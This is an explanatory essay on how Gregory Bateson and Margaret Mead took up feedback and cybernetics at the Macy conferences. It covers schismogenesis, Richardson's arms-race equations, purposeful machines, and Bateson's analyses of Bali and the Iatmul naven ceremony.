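# Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead at the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics

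## What problem did feedback solve for Bateson?

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist and the son of a founder of modern genetics. According to the Institute for Intercultural Studies, he graduated from Cambridge in natural sciences before turning to anthropology. In 1936 he married Margaret Mead (1901–1978), an American anthropologist who had become known for *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928). Between 1946 and 1953 they met with mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and psychiatrists at the ten Macy conferences. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, grew out of these meetings.

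Bateson came to the conferences with a problem from New Guinea, where he had seen people goad each other, step by step, into more and more extreme behaviour. He could describe the process but could not explain why it usually stopped before it wrecked the society.

Bateson found his answer in feedback. In a system with feedback, some of the system's output, or some report of its effect, comes back and alters what the system does next. This is circular causality, in which an effect acts on its own cause through a chain of steps. In positive feedback, a deviation produces an effect that enlarges it, and the result is a runaway if nothing limits the growth. In negative feedback, the effect reduces the deviation. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. Self-correction is a system's use of negative feedback to hold a variable near some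 value or to steer towards a goal.

### Schismogenesis

Bateson worked among the Iatmul, a people of the Sepik River, from 1929 into the 1930s. His 1936 book about them, *Naven*, is named after one of their ceremonies. Its best-known idea is schismogenesis, which Bateson defined as "differentiation in the norms of individual behaviour resulting from cumulative interaction" (quoted in Flavin, *Bateson's Naven*, 1989). In other words, people or groups change by reacting to each other's reactions, and the changes add up.

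Schismogenesis comes in two kinds. In complementary schismogenesis, the two sides do opposite things, and each side's behavior encourages the other's. Iatmul men showed off while the women watched and admired them. Bateson thought that the admiring audience encouraged the men to show off more, while the show drew the audence together and prompted more admiration. In symmetrical schismogenesis, each side responds to the other with the same kind of behavior. When Iatmul boys went through their painful initiation, rival groups of initiators competed to treat the novices more harshly, each responding to the other's severity with its own.

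The first example is weaker than it looks. Flavin objects that Bateson treated watching as submitting, although the women shaped the performance as much as they received it. When Bateson asked whether the wider contrast between the sexes was also escalating, the only evidence he felt able to offer was that men caricatured the mourning songs of widows. That shows a single reaction, which is far from enough to establish escalation. The idea has held up better as a description of a form interaction can take than as a finding about the Iatmul.

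Bateson meant schismogenesis to apply generally. In a 1935 article on culture contact, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972), he gave boasting met with boasting as a clear example of the symmetrical form and assertion met with submission as an example of the complementary form. He wrote that either form, if unrestrained, would end in hostility and the breakdown of the whole system. He thought the nations of Europe were already far along in the symmetrical form and "ready to fly at each other's throats".

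Bateson's most interesting suggestion in 1935 about what restrains this process was that a little of one kind of behaviour may steady a relationship made mostly of the other. A squire and his villagers have an unequal and not always comfortable relationship. If the squire plays in the village cricket match even once a year, this may have a disproportionately large effect on the relationship, because for one afternoon he and the villagers are rivals on the same terms. Bateson was still using the example in a 1976 interview that Kleiner and Brand reprinted in *News That Stayed News* (1986), though by then it concerned bosses and workers. He said that when they play cricket together, it does not matter who wins. The remedy also works in reverse, since a husband and wife locked in a quarrel feel much better when one of them sprains an ankle and has to depend on the other.

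The 1935 article lists other possible brakes, among them trade in which each side needs what the other sells, and a common enemy. All are plausible, but a brake alone does not explain stability. A match held every August, whatever the state of feeling in the village, supplies a fixed amount of relief, which will be too small if resentment grows fast enough. Explaining why the village holds together over the years also requires a link by which growing strain itself brings on more of whatever relieves it. Bateson had identified the strain and the relief but had no general account of this link.

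### Richardson's arms race

In 1939 he came upon the same problem in mathematical form. Lewis Fry Richardson was an English mathematician and Quaker who had refused to bear arms in the First World War and served with the ambulances instead. His monograph "Generalized Foreign Politics" (1939) treated an arms race as a pair of equations. With the same constants for both nations, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

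dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two nations' levels of armament, t is time in years, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first nation is adding to its arms. The constant k measures how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms. The constant a measures "fatigue", the drag that a nation's own armaments put on its resources, and g stands for standing grievance, a push to arm that would exist even if the other side had no arms.

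If the two nations start with equal armaments (x = y) and have no grievances, each equation reduces to dx/dt = (k − a)x. With k = 0.3 and a = 0.2, armaments grow at 10 per cent a year and double about every seven years. Fatigue slows the race throughout, but fear outweighs it, so armaments grow without limit.

If fatigue rises to a = 0.4, with k still at 0.3 and grievance at g = 1, the equation becomes dx/dt = 1 − 0.1x. At x = 10 the level of arms stops changing. The nations build below 10 and cut back above it, and the distance to 10 halves about every seven years. Their fear and grievance haven't lessened, but in this model the race settles whenever a is larger than k and otherwise runs away.

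In the interview that Kleiner and Brand reprint, Bateson says that Richardson's appendix reworked the equations in terms of the difference between the two sides, so that each nation was spurred by how far the other was ahead. He says this was plainly his own subject, the symmetrical schismogenesis of the Iatmul. He then wrote to Richardson about the opposite case, in which one side's weakness provokes the other's aggression. He recalled that Richardson worked out the algebra and replied that it was very unpromising, that he did not recommend nations to get into it, and that the instabilities were serious. This account is Bateson's own, given more than thirty years after the exchange.

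The mathematics supports the verdict. In a 1949 essay on Bali, Bateson wrote that A responds to B − A in rivalry and to A − B in the complementary case. The simplest version of the complementary case is dx/dt = c(x − y) and dy/dt = c(y − x), where x and y stand for the two sides and c is the strength of the reaction. The gap between the sides then grows exponentially at the rate 2c, so with c = 0.1 per year it doubles in about three and a half years. The total x + y never changes, so the stronger side gains exactly what the weaker side loses, and the weaker side's figure eventually drops below zero. Bateson liked this because he thought a negative quantity was a fair image of submission.

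If the signs are reversed, to c(y − x), the gap shrinks instead, so two rivals who only want to catch up will draw level and stop. For rivalry to escalate, each must respond to the other's full strength, as in Richardson's first equations, or want to be ahead rather than even. Bateson did not discuss this, but he did see that the two stimulus terms are exact opposites, and he was tempted to conclude that this is why cricket helps. If dominance is driven by A − B and rivalry by B − A, the two will partly cancel. He offered this only as a tempting idea, and the algebra alone cannot show that a squire and his villagers follow either formula.

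Richardson's fatigue term is negative feedback, since more arms mean more drain, and more drain means less arming. Bateson therefore had a worked example of a self-limiting race in 1939, yet in the foreword to *Steps* he wrote that his early work had brought him to the edge of cybernetics and that he "lacked the concept of negative feedback". These can both be true, because he had the mechanism in only one model, under the name "fatigue", which gives no hint that the same arrangement might be found in an engine, a body or a village.

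### Purpose without a future cause

Another obstacle was that Bateson would not allow himself the natural explanation of the cricket match, that it exists in order to keep the peace. This is teleology, the explanation of a thing by the purpose or end it serves. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word to a Latin treatise of 1728 by the philosopher Christian Wolff. The idea goes back to Aristotle's "final cause". The trouble with it is that the peace comes after the match, so if the peace explains the match, something later is producing something earlier.

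By Bateson's account, anthropologists of his school were not allowed to explain things by their purpose. He told Brand that *Naven* was "a disciplined book, written without teleology". The rule was perhaps stricter in principle than in practice. Bateson's 1935 article discusses Bronisław Malinowski and his pupils, who showed how nearly the whole of a culture could be seen as a mechanism for satisfying one human need or another, and it is a short step from there to saying that the culture exists because of the need. But Bateson took the rule seriously, so although he could describe how a society might break apart, he had to avoid the most obvious terms for describing how it stayed together.

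"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gave Bateson a different vocabulary. The seven-page essay was written by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Bateson had heard the ideas at a meeting in 1942, before they were published.

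In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) begin by studying an object only through its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, ignoring what it is made of. This lets them describe animals and machines in the same terms. They then set aside passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown object, in which the object supplies none of the energy.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A roulette wheel's behaviour is not purposeful, because its makers designed it to have no goal. Neither is a clock's, because its movement, though regular, is not directed towards any final state. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, and so is that of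 a person lifting a glass of water. The paper points out that the person chooses to take the drink and the movements follow, without the person selecting which muscles to contract or in what order.

The next step was the one that mattered to Bateson, because it explained how a goal that has not been reached can guide what happens now. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour teleological when the object is "controlled by the margin of error at which the object stands" from its goal. At each moment, the torpedo receives a signal from the target and turns to reduce the angle between its own heading and the target's direction. The hit lies in the future and may never happen, but the angle that moves the rudder exists now. No later event has to cause an earlier one, and the whole sequence can be as deterministic as the fall of a stone.

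"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback continuously corrects. A snake striking at a frog has a goal and must have seen the frog first, but the strike is too fast for any new signal from the frog to alter it. The paper therefore classes the strike as purposeful but non-teleological. It argues that teleology had been discredited because people defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, and that when scientists rejected such causes, they also abandoned the study of purpose.

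The signal that travels round a feedback loop carries information. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an account from inside the group, treats this as the central point and the energy involved as irrelevant. The idea would have appealed to an anthropologist because a boast or a show of deference can change a great deal while carrying almost no energy.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition of purpose let in too much and left out the main thing. Almost any working object ends up in some definite relation to something, so the phrase about a final condition excludes very little. When we say that a man acts on purpose, we mean that he wants something and believes his action will help him get it. A record of his movements contains neither the want nor the belief. He may even be hunting for something that does not exist, in which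 case there is no target to send a signal back.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, without Bigelow. They argued that science can use the notion of purpose only if it can recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about the inner nature of whatever performs it. They added that the methods that work for machines are the only fruitful ones for studying people too. Their reply defends a research method more than it answers Taylor's objection. Taylor seems right that steering by error is not the same as wanting, and the case of a missing target is a real difficulty for anyone who refuses to consider what happens inside the searcher.

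Bateson, however, needed a weaker claim than the one his new colleagues were making. He had to explain how a village might hold together when nobody in it has that aim, and a loop that reduces deviations is enough to do this without showing that the village itself wants to hold together. His question, as he put it in the interview with Brand, was why these systems don't "blow their tops", and he said the idea of negative feedback made it possible to answer.

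Bateson's later essay *Conscious Purpose versus Nature* explains that for a causal circle to regulate itself, it must contain a link where more of one thing means less of the next. In a steam engine with a governor, the engine drives a shaft on which two weighted balls spin. The faster the engine runs, the wider the balls swing, and the wider they swing, the less fuel the engine gets. A circle of boasting has no such link. If louder boasting made the audience walk out sooner, the circle would have one, and the same people, just as vain, might settle at a bearable level. Bateson's *Mind and Nature* (1979) calls escalating circles "anciently familiar", but he could now ask of any circle, in a tribe or an engine, whether it contained the reversing link and where.

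### The automatic helmsman

A reversing link does not guarantee a steady result. Bateson's example was a machine steering a ship due east across the Atlantic. The machine reads the angle between the ship's heading and east and moves the rudder to reduce it. But the ship is still turning when it points east, and its momentum carries it past. The machine then corrects the error on the other side, and the ship will "go yawing all across the Atlantic", as Bateson put it, a behavior engineers call hunting.

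The arithmetic is short. Let e be the error in degrees, e' the rate at which the error is changing and e'' the rate at which e' is changing, which is what the rudder controls. Choose the unit of time to keep the constants at 1, and ignore the resistance of the water. Correction by error alone is then

e'' = −e

If the ship starts 10° off course and not turning, it swings to 10° off on the other side, swings back, and repeats this forever. The feedback is always negative, but it fails to steady the ship because the error is zero when the heading is correct, so the machine does nothing just when the ship is turning fastest.

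The cure is to let the rate of turn count as well:

e'' = −e − e'

While the ship swings back towards east, the new term opposes the swing, more strongly the faster the ship turns. The rudder moves to the other side before the ship reaches its course. From the same 10° start, the ship now overshoots by only about 1.6°, and the next swing back is under 0.3°.

Bateson called this "feed forward" and described it as a second machine on top of the first that measures how fast the ship is correcting its error. The description is sound, but the name is misleading because the signal still comes from the error. Engineers call this derivative or rate feedback, and reserve "feedforward" for acting on a disturbance before any error appears, as when a sailor sees a gust darken the water and moves the tiller before the boat turns.

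In the 1943 essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues note that a machine which overshoots badly gets a stronger signal to turn back, so it may swing wider each time and miss its target. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that governs coordination. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest but shakes more and more as it carries a glass of water towards the mouth. This makes feedback harder to apply to societies, because a corrective custom may either calm a conflict or set it swinging, depending on how quickly and how strongly people respond. Bateson acknowledged this in a footnote to the Bali essay, writing that the same circuit may correct itself or escalate depending, among other things, on how long a signal takes to travel round it.

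## What did Bateson and Mead do at the Macy conferences?

Bateson and Mead first heard about feedback in May 1942, at a small invitation-only meeting called "Cerebral Inhibition". The organiser, Frank Fremont-Smith, ran the medical office of the Macy Foundation, a New York charity that funded medical research. The programme covered hypnosis and the conditioned reflex, but according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, Rosenblueth's presentation on goal-seeking in animals and machines caught everyone's attention. He published this work with Wiener and Bigelow the following year. Bateson and Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist who studied the nervous system, both saw at once that it bore on their own problems. Mead later said she was so absorbed that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth.

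In the 1976 interview that Kleiner and Brand reprint, Bateson said that most of the talk about feedback took place over lunch, and Mead disagreed. Feedback was not on the programme, which gives Bateson's account some support. But Rosenblueth may well have addressed the meeting and then continued the discussion over lunch, and Bateson and Mead were both recalling a conversation from thirty-four years earlier.

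Bateson spent part of the war in the Pacific. When he came back in 1945, he asked Fremont-Smith for a conference on the 1942 ideas. Fremont-Smith had just arranged one, with McCulloch, who had been asking for it since 1942, as chair. The plan was to invite biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, and Bateson persuaded Fremont-Smith to add social and behavioural scientists.

### The group and its records

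Fremont-Smith wanted conversation more than papers. Each meeting lasted about two days, at first twice a year and from 1949 once a year. About twenty people formed a core group, and more than forty guests also came, most of them only once. McCulloch chaired all ten meetings. In *Cybernetics*, a collection of essays and archive documents, Pias (2004) describes how McCulloch tried to keep the disciplines balanced, with three mathematicians, three physiologists, three psychiatrists and so on, and turned away people who asked to come. The balance was only rough, since most participants worked on the nervous system or in psychology, as Whitaker (2003) points out in *The Macy Conferences*. Bateson and Mead were the only anthropologists in the core group.

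Nobody published proceedings of the first five meetings. Attempts to record them mostly failed, and Mead's notes are in a private shorthand that nobody else can read. McCulloch wrote an account of the first three, and an archive holds his *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946), a file of 27 pages. The discussion is in print for only four of the ten meetings, from the sixth, in 1949, to the ninth. One of the editors, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, thought the tenth so empty that he threatened to resign if its proceedings appeared, so the others settled for printing only the papers. The subtitle of the modern reissue, Pias's *Cybernetics* (2016), includes the years 1946–1953, which a library catalogue corrects to 1949–1953.

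Historians depend on letters, summaries and memories for the earlier meetings. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian, contacted as many participants as he could. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), he warns that he was an outsider to the social sciences and that his book is not a source for technical details.

The date of the first meeting is uncertain. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* gives 8–9 March 1946, while a reference article, *Macy conferences*, gives 21–22 March. The earlier date is better supported, because the Society compiled its list largely from Heims and the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who wrote the two main histories.

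### March 1946

McCulloch arranged the first programme in pairs. The mathematician John von Neumann described the new digital computers, and the physiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described nerve cells. Wiener talked about machines that regulate themselves or seek a target, and Rosenblueth about purposeful behaviour in living things. McCulloch explained how networks of simplified neurons could carry out logic. For example, a neuron that fires only when two others fire together acts as a logical "and".

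Bateson spoke next, paired with the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop, who drew comparisons with physics. Bateson argued that the social sciences lacked sound theory, using examples from his fieldwork in the 1930s. He then distinguished learning from learning to learn, which means getting better at a kind of learning by practising it. Someone who memorises a list of nonsense syllables has learned the list. If the twentieth list takes half as long as the first, that person has also learned something about memorising lists. Bateson asked whether computers could do either, and if so, how.

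A little arithmetic makes the difference clearer. By McCulloch's later account, the group at first defined learning as a change in transition probabilities, the chances that a system in one state will go next to another. Suppose a rat in a maze turns the right way with probability p, and each trial closes a fraction r of the gap between p and certainty:

new p = p + r(1 − p)

A rat that starts at p = 0.5 needs 16 trials to reach 0.9 if r = 0.1, and 8 if r = 0.2. Learning changes p, and learning to learn changes r. A programmer could also write a rule for changing r, so the harder form of Bateson's question is whether a machine could find such a rule on its own.

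The surviving accounts record no answer to the question about learning that Bateson asked at the first meeting. The question came up again in 1952, when the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed the group his homeostat, a machine that reset its own connections until it became stable. Bigelow and Walter Pitts, McCulloch's mathematical collaborator, pressed Ashby to explain how it learned. They were right to press him, because finding one stable arrangement this way does not shorten the next search. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, participants rarely discussed learning at the conferences.

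### Bateson's own meeting

Wiener and von Neumann told the March meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, although no economist or political scientist ever joined the group. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld suggested a separate meeting to introduce social scientists to the new ideas. Bateson organised it that September under the title "Teleological Mechanisms in Society", and Wiener and von Neumann came to explain their work. The guests included Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, two sociologists who later drew heavily on systems ideas. Neither attended any of the ten conferences, so Bateson's meeting was their only direct contact with the group.

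Participants at the September meeting also asked the main group to clarify two terms from psychology, "field" and "Gestalt". Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive organised wholes, such as a melody, rather than assembling them from separate sensations. Wolfgang Köhler, a leader of the school, attributed this to continuous fields in the brain. His account conflicted with that of McCulloch and Pitts, who modelled the brain as a net of separate units that either fire or stay silent.

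In October the group discussed the request, but its members could not agree on what the words meant, so they decided to wait for Köhler. Bateson told McCulloch he was now afraid that a conference across disciplines would be diverted into a quarrel within one of them. When Köhler spoke in October 1947, Pitts and McCulloch attacked his theory as having no empirical basis. Molly Harrower, a psychologist in the core group, was so disappointed by his reception that she threatened to resign, and she left before the sixth meeting. Bateson's fear had been justified, although his own September meeting had helped to raise the subject.

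Bateson had less success recruiting new members. In March 1947 the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson spoke on child psychiatry, and Bateson and the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson wanted him in the core group. Others found his approach too loose and blocked his membership. Erikson was himself uncomfortable with all the talk of machines.

### Language, codes and translation

At the fifth meeting, in spring 1948, Bateson and Mead devoted a whole day to language. The guests included the linguist Roman Jakobson and Dorothy Lee, who spoke the next day on the concept of "I" in language. The biophysicist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had wanted as a permanent member, also attended. He never came back, and about twenty years later he told Heims that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

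Delbrück's verdict is hard to assess because no proceedings survive and nobody recorded his reasons. As a biophysicist, he may have found a day of linguistics irrelevant. His memory may also have sharpened with time, as the American Society for Cybernetics suggests. The anthropologists' choice of subject clearly didn't help win over Delbrück, the person von Neumann most wanted to recruit.

In 1949 the group took the name "cybernetics" from Wiener's 1948 book and asked Heinz von Foerster, a newly arrived electrical engineer, to edit its proceedings. Mead and Teuber became assistant editors. Speakers could first review their remarks and, as McCulloch told a correspondent, "delete the more objectionable phrases". Besides correcting the English, the editors then smoothed and condensed the rest into readable dialogue. They kept some first names and jokes to make the talk seem alive.

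Mead also helped shape the published record. Von Foerster drafted a preface to the eighth volume, but she and Teuber rewrote it so thoroughly that, according to Pias, scarcely a word stayed where it had been. In the draft, von Foerster had written that after six years the members still had no jargon of their own and relied on tone of voice to understand each other. He called the conferences "an experiment with a set of conceptual models". Cutting the remark about tone of voice is a loss, because readers of the printed volume cannot hear what he said members relied on.

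Bateson's best-documented intervention at the seventh meeting, in March 1950, was to ask the group to say clearly what "analog" and "digital" meant. Ralph Gerard, a neurophysiologist, had opened by arguing that the brain is more analog than digital, and the debate had soon frustrated many of those present. Bateson also reminded them of the confusion over Köhler.

McCulloch distinguished analog from digital devices in his *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, which he presented in 1953. An analog device represents a number by the size of something continuous, such as a length or a voltage, while a digital device represents it by which of several separate, stable states its parts are in. A slide rule is analog, and its errors fall in the last digit, which the user reads by eye. Adding a digit requires a more finely made rule. On an abacus, which is digital,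 a slip can make any digit wrong, but adding a digit requires only one more wire.

The brain does not fit neatly into either class. A nerve cell either fires or does not, which looks digital, while the concentration of a hormone varies continuously. Bateson's demand was sensible because people who said "the brain is digital" and people who said "the brain is analog" could have had different parts of it in mind. The distinction was later used well outside engineering. The therapist Paul Watzlawick, who had read the transactions, held that all human communication has a digital aspect, with an elaborate grammar but little power to express relationships, and an analog aspect with the opposite strengths.

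At the same meeting, Mead widened the discussion of a paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider on how far speech can be distorted and remain intelligible. A sound wave rises and falls about a central line. Listeners can still understand the words after an engineer has cut off so much of the peaks that almost nothing remains except the moments at which the wave crosses that line.

In the published discussion, Mead turned this into a question about foreign languages: "Is this a translation or isn't it? What is translation?" She said the answer depended on how people frame the languages, and that what counts as translation for one person may not for another. Some people class all European languages together, so learning another seems ordinary, while learning Hawaiian or Japanese seems a different kind of task. The others added their own stories.

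Mead's comment about translation was a digression from Licklider's graphs, but she could have connected the two more closely. A listener can follow badly damaged speech only by supplying what is missing, which requires already knowing the language. Intelligibility therefore depends partly on the listener, which is close to what Mead was saying about translation. At the same meeting, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the related point that printed English is redundant, meaning that its patterns let a reader predict much of what comes next.

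Mead often answered general claims this way, with a case from another society. When the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie generalised about human beings, she told him: "If you look at some other cultures, you don't necessarily find that same contrast". Kubie carried on. Bateson was harsher with him in 1950, objecting that the tenets of psychoanalysis lacked objectivity, while the mathematician Pitts complained that he could find no coherent theory in it.

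### Humour and paradox

Wiener and von Neumann stopped coming after the seventh meeting. Bateson seems to have missed the eighth, in March 1951. According to some accounts, both anthropologists attended every conference, but the American Society for Cybernetics lists Bateson as absent that year. The society acknowledges that its attendance lists are incomplete, but a specific absence is more likely to be right than a general statement that both always attended.

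He returned in March 1952 with a paper on humour. In an excerpt in systemagazin's *The Position of Humor in Human Communication*, he begins by describing laughter as one of three common convulsive behaviours in daily life, along with grief and orgasm. He then argued that paradox is the key to humour, and finally that it lies at the heart of all human communication.

The standard example of a paradox is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true, so the reasoning is circular. A friendly insult is structured a little like this, because the words are hostile but the tone cancels them. A listener who attends only to the words will miss the joke. The idea probably appealed to Bateson because he had spent years studying circular processes between people. Extending it from jokes to all communication is a much larger step, though, since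 a train timetable, for example, doesn't seem to involve any paradox.

At least ten people discussed the paper, including Ashby, Kubie, Pitts, Mead and McCulloch. At the same meeting, Gerard spoke on how nerve cells excite and inhibit one another, and Bateson asked how such fine detail could be related to broader questions of philosophy and knowledge. Bigelow told the social scientists that they had become fascinated by mathematics and were accepting its results without understanding their limits.

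### What the group agreed on

At the last meeting, in April 1953, McCulloch had the job of stating what the group had agreed on. He began by saying that their most notable agreement was to have "learned to know one another a bit better", and that their consensus had never been unanimous. Over several thousand words, he then went through the points on which he believed most of them agreed. He also explained that he had deliberately given the floor to whoever disagreed. People who understood and agreed said nothing, so the transactions probably exaggerate the group's disagreements.

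In his summary, he called the negative feedback that social anthropologists had reported in isolated communities the most complex case the group had heard. It could involve many interwoven loops, running through kinship, forms of address, teasing, praise and the rituals of eating. He also mentioned arms races and the banter that leads to fights between boys. Both were typical of Bateson's interests, but the summary credited them to members interested in economics and public opinion. He named Mead for observing that when nobody can translate and every word must be taught by pointing, it is best to learn a language from children, because they will repeat a word indefinitely.

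McCulloch also recalled that the group once grew so tired of far-flung uses of feedback that they agreed to drop the subject for the rest of a conference. This gives some support to Whitaker's argument that the 1942 meeting had already supplied the main ideas and excited the social scientists, and that the later conferences mostly spread those ideas. He thinks Mead, Bateson and their friend Lawrence Frank, a promoter of child-development research, might have brought the idea of feedback into social science anyway, but more slowly.

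This is about half right for Bateson, who had the answer to his New Guinea problem by 1943, before the series began. But Whitaker's exception for information theory is a large one. According to McCulloch, during the first five meetings the group came to treat feedback as a matter of information rather than energy. That led them to codes, computers and language, the subjects of nearly everything Bateson and Mead are recorded as discussing from 1948 onwards. Bateson's question about computers and learning to learn also required someone at the meeting who could explain what a computer was, and neither Wiener nor von Neumann had attended in 1942.

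## How did they apply feedback to social life, and did it work?

"Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" (1949) was Bateson's first full attempt to apply the new ideas to his own fieldwork. He and Mead had worked in Bali between 1936 and 1939, and what they saw there did not fit his theory.

### Bali

The theory assumed that people everywhere are prone to escalating exchanges. By 1949 Bateson expected a contest to climb to a peak and then break, as sexual excitement does, rather than follow Richardson's smooth curve, as he had previously thought. He suspected that the hope of this release keeps people in fights they would be sensible to leave.

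Among Balinese adults, Bateson and Mead found almost nothing of the kind. Two men who had quarrelled would register the quarrel with the rajah's local representative and agree that whoever spoke to the other would pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. Nobody tried to reconcile them. Villagers gave a similar explanation for the old ditch around Bajoeng Gede, where the anthropologists worked. If you dug a ditch round your house after a quarrel, your enemy would come, find the ditch, "and then there would be no fight". Storytellers let the tension drop by stopping after a sentence or two and waiting for someone to ask about the plot. Nobody could compete for rank on the village council either, and a man who lost his membership and later came back returned to the same place.

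The claim is perhaps stronger than the evidence. Early in the essay Bateson writes that escalating sequences "were not found in Bali", but by the end he calls them rare. He also mentions, in brackets, that the Balinese kingdom of Karangasem set out to conquer the neighbouring island of Lombok in the eighteenth century, and he admits that nobody had studied the psychology of that war. Registering a quarrel also doesn't reduce the hostility, so it isn't self-correcting in the way a thermostat is. Bateson himself suggested that it holds the relationship where it stands.

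Bateson then asked what the Balinese wanted, if they did not want to win. For contrast, he described game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had set out in 1944. Von Neumann's player wants to maximize a single quantity, such as money. The player can solve any problem in the game, never gets bored, and can lose forever without going bankrupt. Bateson objected that mammals do not work like this. An animal needs both calcium and vitamins, cannot substitute one for the other, and may suffer from too much as well as too little, so it has to keep each within limits.

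Bateson thought the Balinese treated money in much the same way. They saved pennies until they had enough for a ceremony and then spent lavishly. He compared this to what engineers call a relaxation oscillation, in which something builds up slowly and then discharges, like a bucket that fills under a tap until it tips over. The village treasury followed the rule that "the village does not lose", so it never sold an animal for less than it had paid, though the rule did not require it to make a profit.

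A game theorist could answer part of this, since a player's scale may peak in the middle. If x is the player's stock of money and x* is the amount that suits the player best, a player who maximises −(x − x*)² will keep x near x* and give away any excess. This player behaves like Bateson's Balinese but is still maximising. A single scale can also cover calcium and vitamins, because it can depend on whichever is in shorter supply. It cannot represent an animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a possibility that Bateson raised only in passing. His contrast is therefore more effective against players who always want more than against game theory in general.

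To bring the game closer to Bali, Bateson added an umpire who tries to save the players from ruin and may change the rules to do it. He then replaced the umpire with a council of all the players, who look after the stability of the village when they meet and compete for the rest of the week. Finally, he made the players dislike escalation in their daily lives too. He based this on Ashby's argument that a complex system lasts only if no single quantity grows without limit, and that this requires some quantities to stay free to vary, just as a tightrope walker must be free to move the pole to avoid falling.

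The Balinese village did push one quantity, its fines, to the limit. They began small, rose steeply if payment was late, and became enormous if the offender seemed to be defying the village, which also expelled him until he gave in. It might then excuse part of the fine. This is the closest the essay comes to a working feedback loop, because the pressure rises with defiance and falls when it ends. Bateson knew he needed more cases like it. He wrote that Balinese values alone could not keep the society steady, and that anthropologists still had to study how the village stepped in.

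### Mother and infant

If Balinese adults avoided escalation, they had probably been trained to, so Bateson and Mead looked for the training in childhood. Bateson describes how a mother would start a small flirtation with her child. The child responded, and for a few moments each excited the other. Then, just as the child threw its arms round her neck, her attention wandered. The child usually worked itself up towards a tantrum. The mother either watched with enjoyment or, if the child hit her, brushed off the blows without anger.

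Mead treated a mother and infant as a single circuit, in which each one's learned response is the other's next stimulus. A baby cries, its mother picks it up, and it stops. She learns to pick it up sooner, the baby learns to cry for her, and there is little point in asking which is training the other. Bateson generalised the idea in his 1958 epilogue to *Naven*. Someone who has learned to expect rivalry acts in ways that teach other people to expect it too, and their behaviour then confirms the first person's expectation.

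The Balinese version of the circuit has a reversing link, since the mother turns away as the child's excitement approaches its peak. Bateson suggested that she may dislike this kind of involvement, or that the child may be learning to distrust it. If both are true, a girl who learns this distrust may grow up to turn away from her own children, repeating the loop in the next generation. That would help explain why the pattern lasts, but three years of fieldwork is too short to follow a baby girl into motherhood. Bateson conceded in a footnote that the data contained no clue to how the learning worked, and he left that problem to laboratory experiments.

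### The naven ceremony as a governor

The epilogue also returned to the ceremony that gave *Naven* its name. The ceremony centres on a man and his sister's child, often a nephew but sometimes a niece. The child may prompt it by boasting in front of the uncle or by achieving something, such as killing an enemy, making sago or catching a fish. The uncle dresses as a woman, clowns about and goes looking for the child, who gives him valuables. Some of the women dress as men and swagger.

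In 1936 Bateson suggested that rivalry and its complementary opposite might limit each other. In *Naven*, Bateson (1958) called this "at best an unsatisfactory explanation", because the two would balance only by coincidence. After the Macy conferences he knew to look for a way for more rivalry to cause more of its opposite, and he found one on page 8 of his own book. A nephew who boasts in front of his uncle makes himself the uncle's rival. The uncle responds with an exaggerated show of submission, leaving the nephew nobody to compete against. On a later visit, Bateson learned that if a baby wets its uncle's lap, the uncle will threaten naven.

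Bateson also looked for the reverse process, in which too much complementary behaviour would set off rivalry. In the village of Tambunum, when two little boys did something that looked homosexual to their friends, the friends gave them sticks and made them fight.

An engineer checking this circuit would ask what it controls, what senses a change, what corrects it and what sets the limit.

| Part of the circuit | What the ethnography shows | What Bateson infers |
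|---|---|---|
| Variable | Boasts and achievements by a sister's child | Rivalry between clans |
| Sensor | The uncle, who hears the boast | More rivalry between clans leads to more boasting at uncles |
| Corrector | The uncle's clowning and submission | Rivalry between the clans falls afterwards |
| Limit | Boasting at an uncle is bad manners | Naven becomes frequent enough to stop a split |

Bateson admitted that only statistics could establish the inferences, and that the statistics would be extremely difficult to collect. He had witnessed five naven when he wrote the book. His best argument was that an uncle and nephew usually belong to different clans, so when two clans quarrel, some of the insults will pass between uncles and nephews and trigger the ritual. This makes the sensor plausible, but it does not show that the ritual then calms the clans.

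He also had to stretch the idea of a boast to cover achievements. When he asked Iatmul people about the occasions for naven, they listed achievements first and mentioned boasting as an afterthought. Bateson decided that boasting was the basic case and achievements were examples of it, since success also raises a nephew towards his uncle's level. This explanation is hard to apply to a girl who has caught a fish, because she does not seem to be her uncle's rival.

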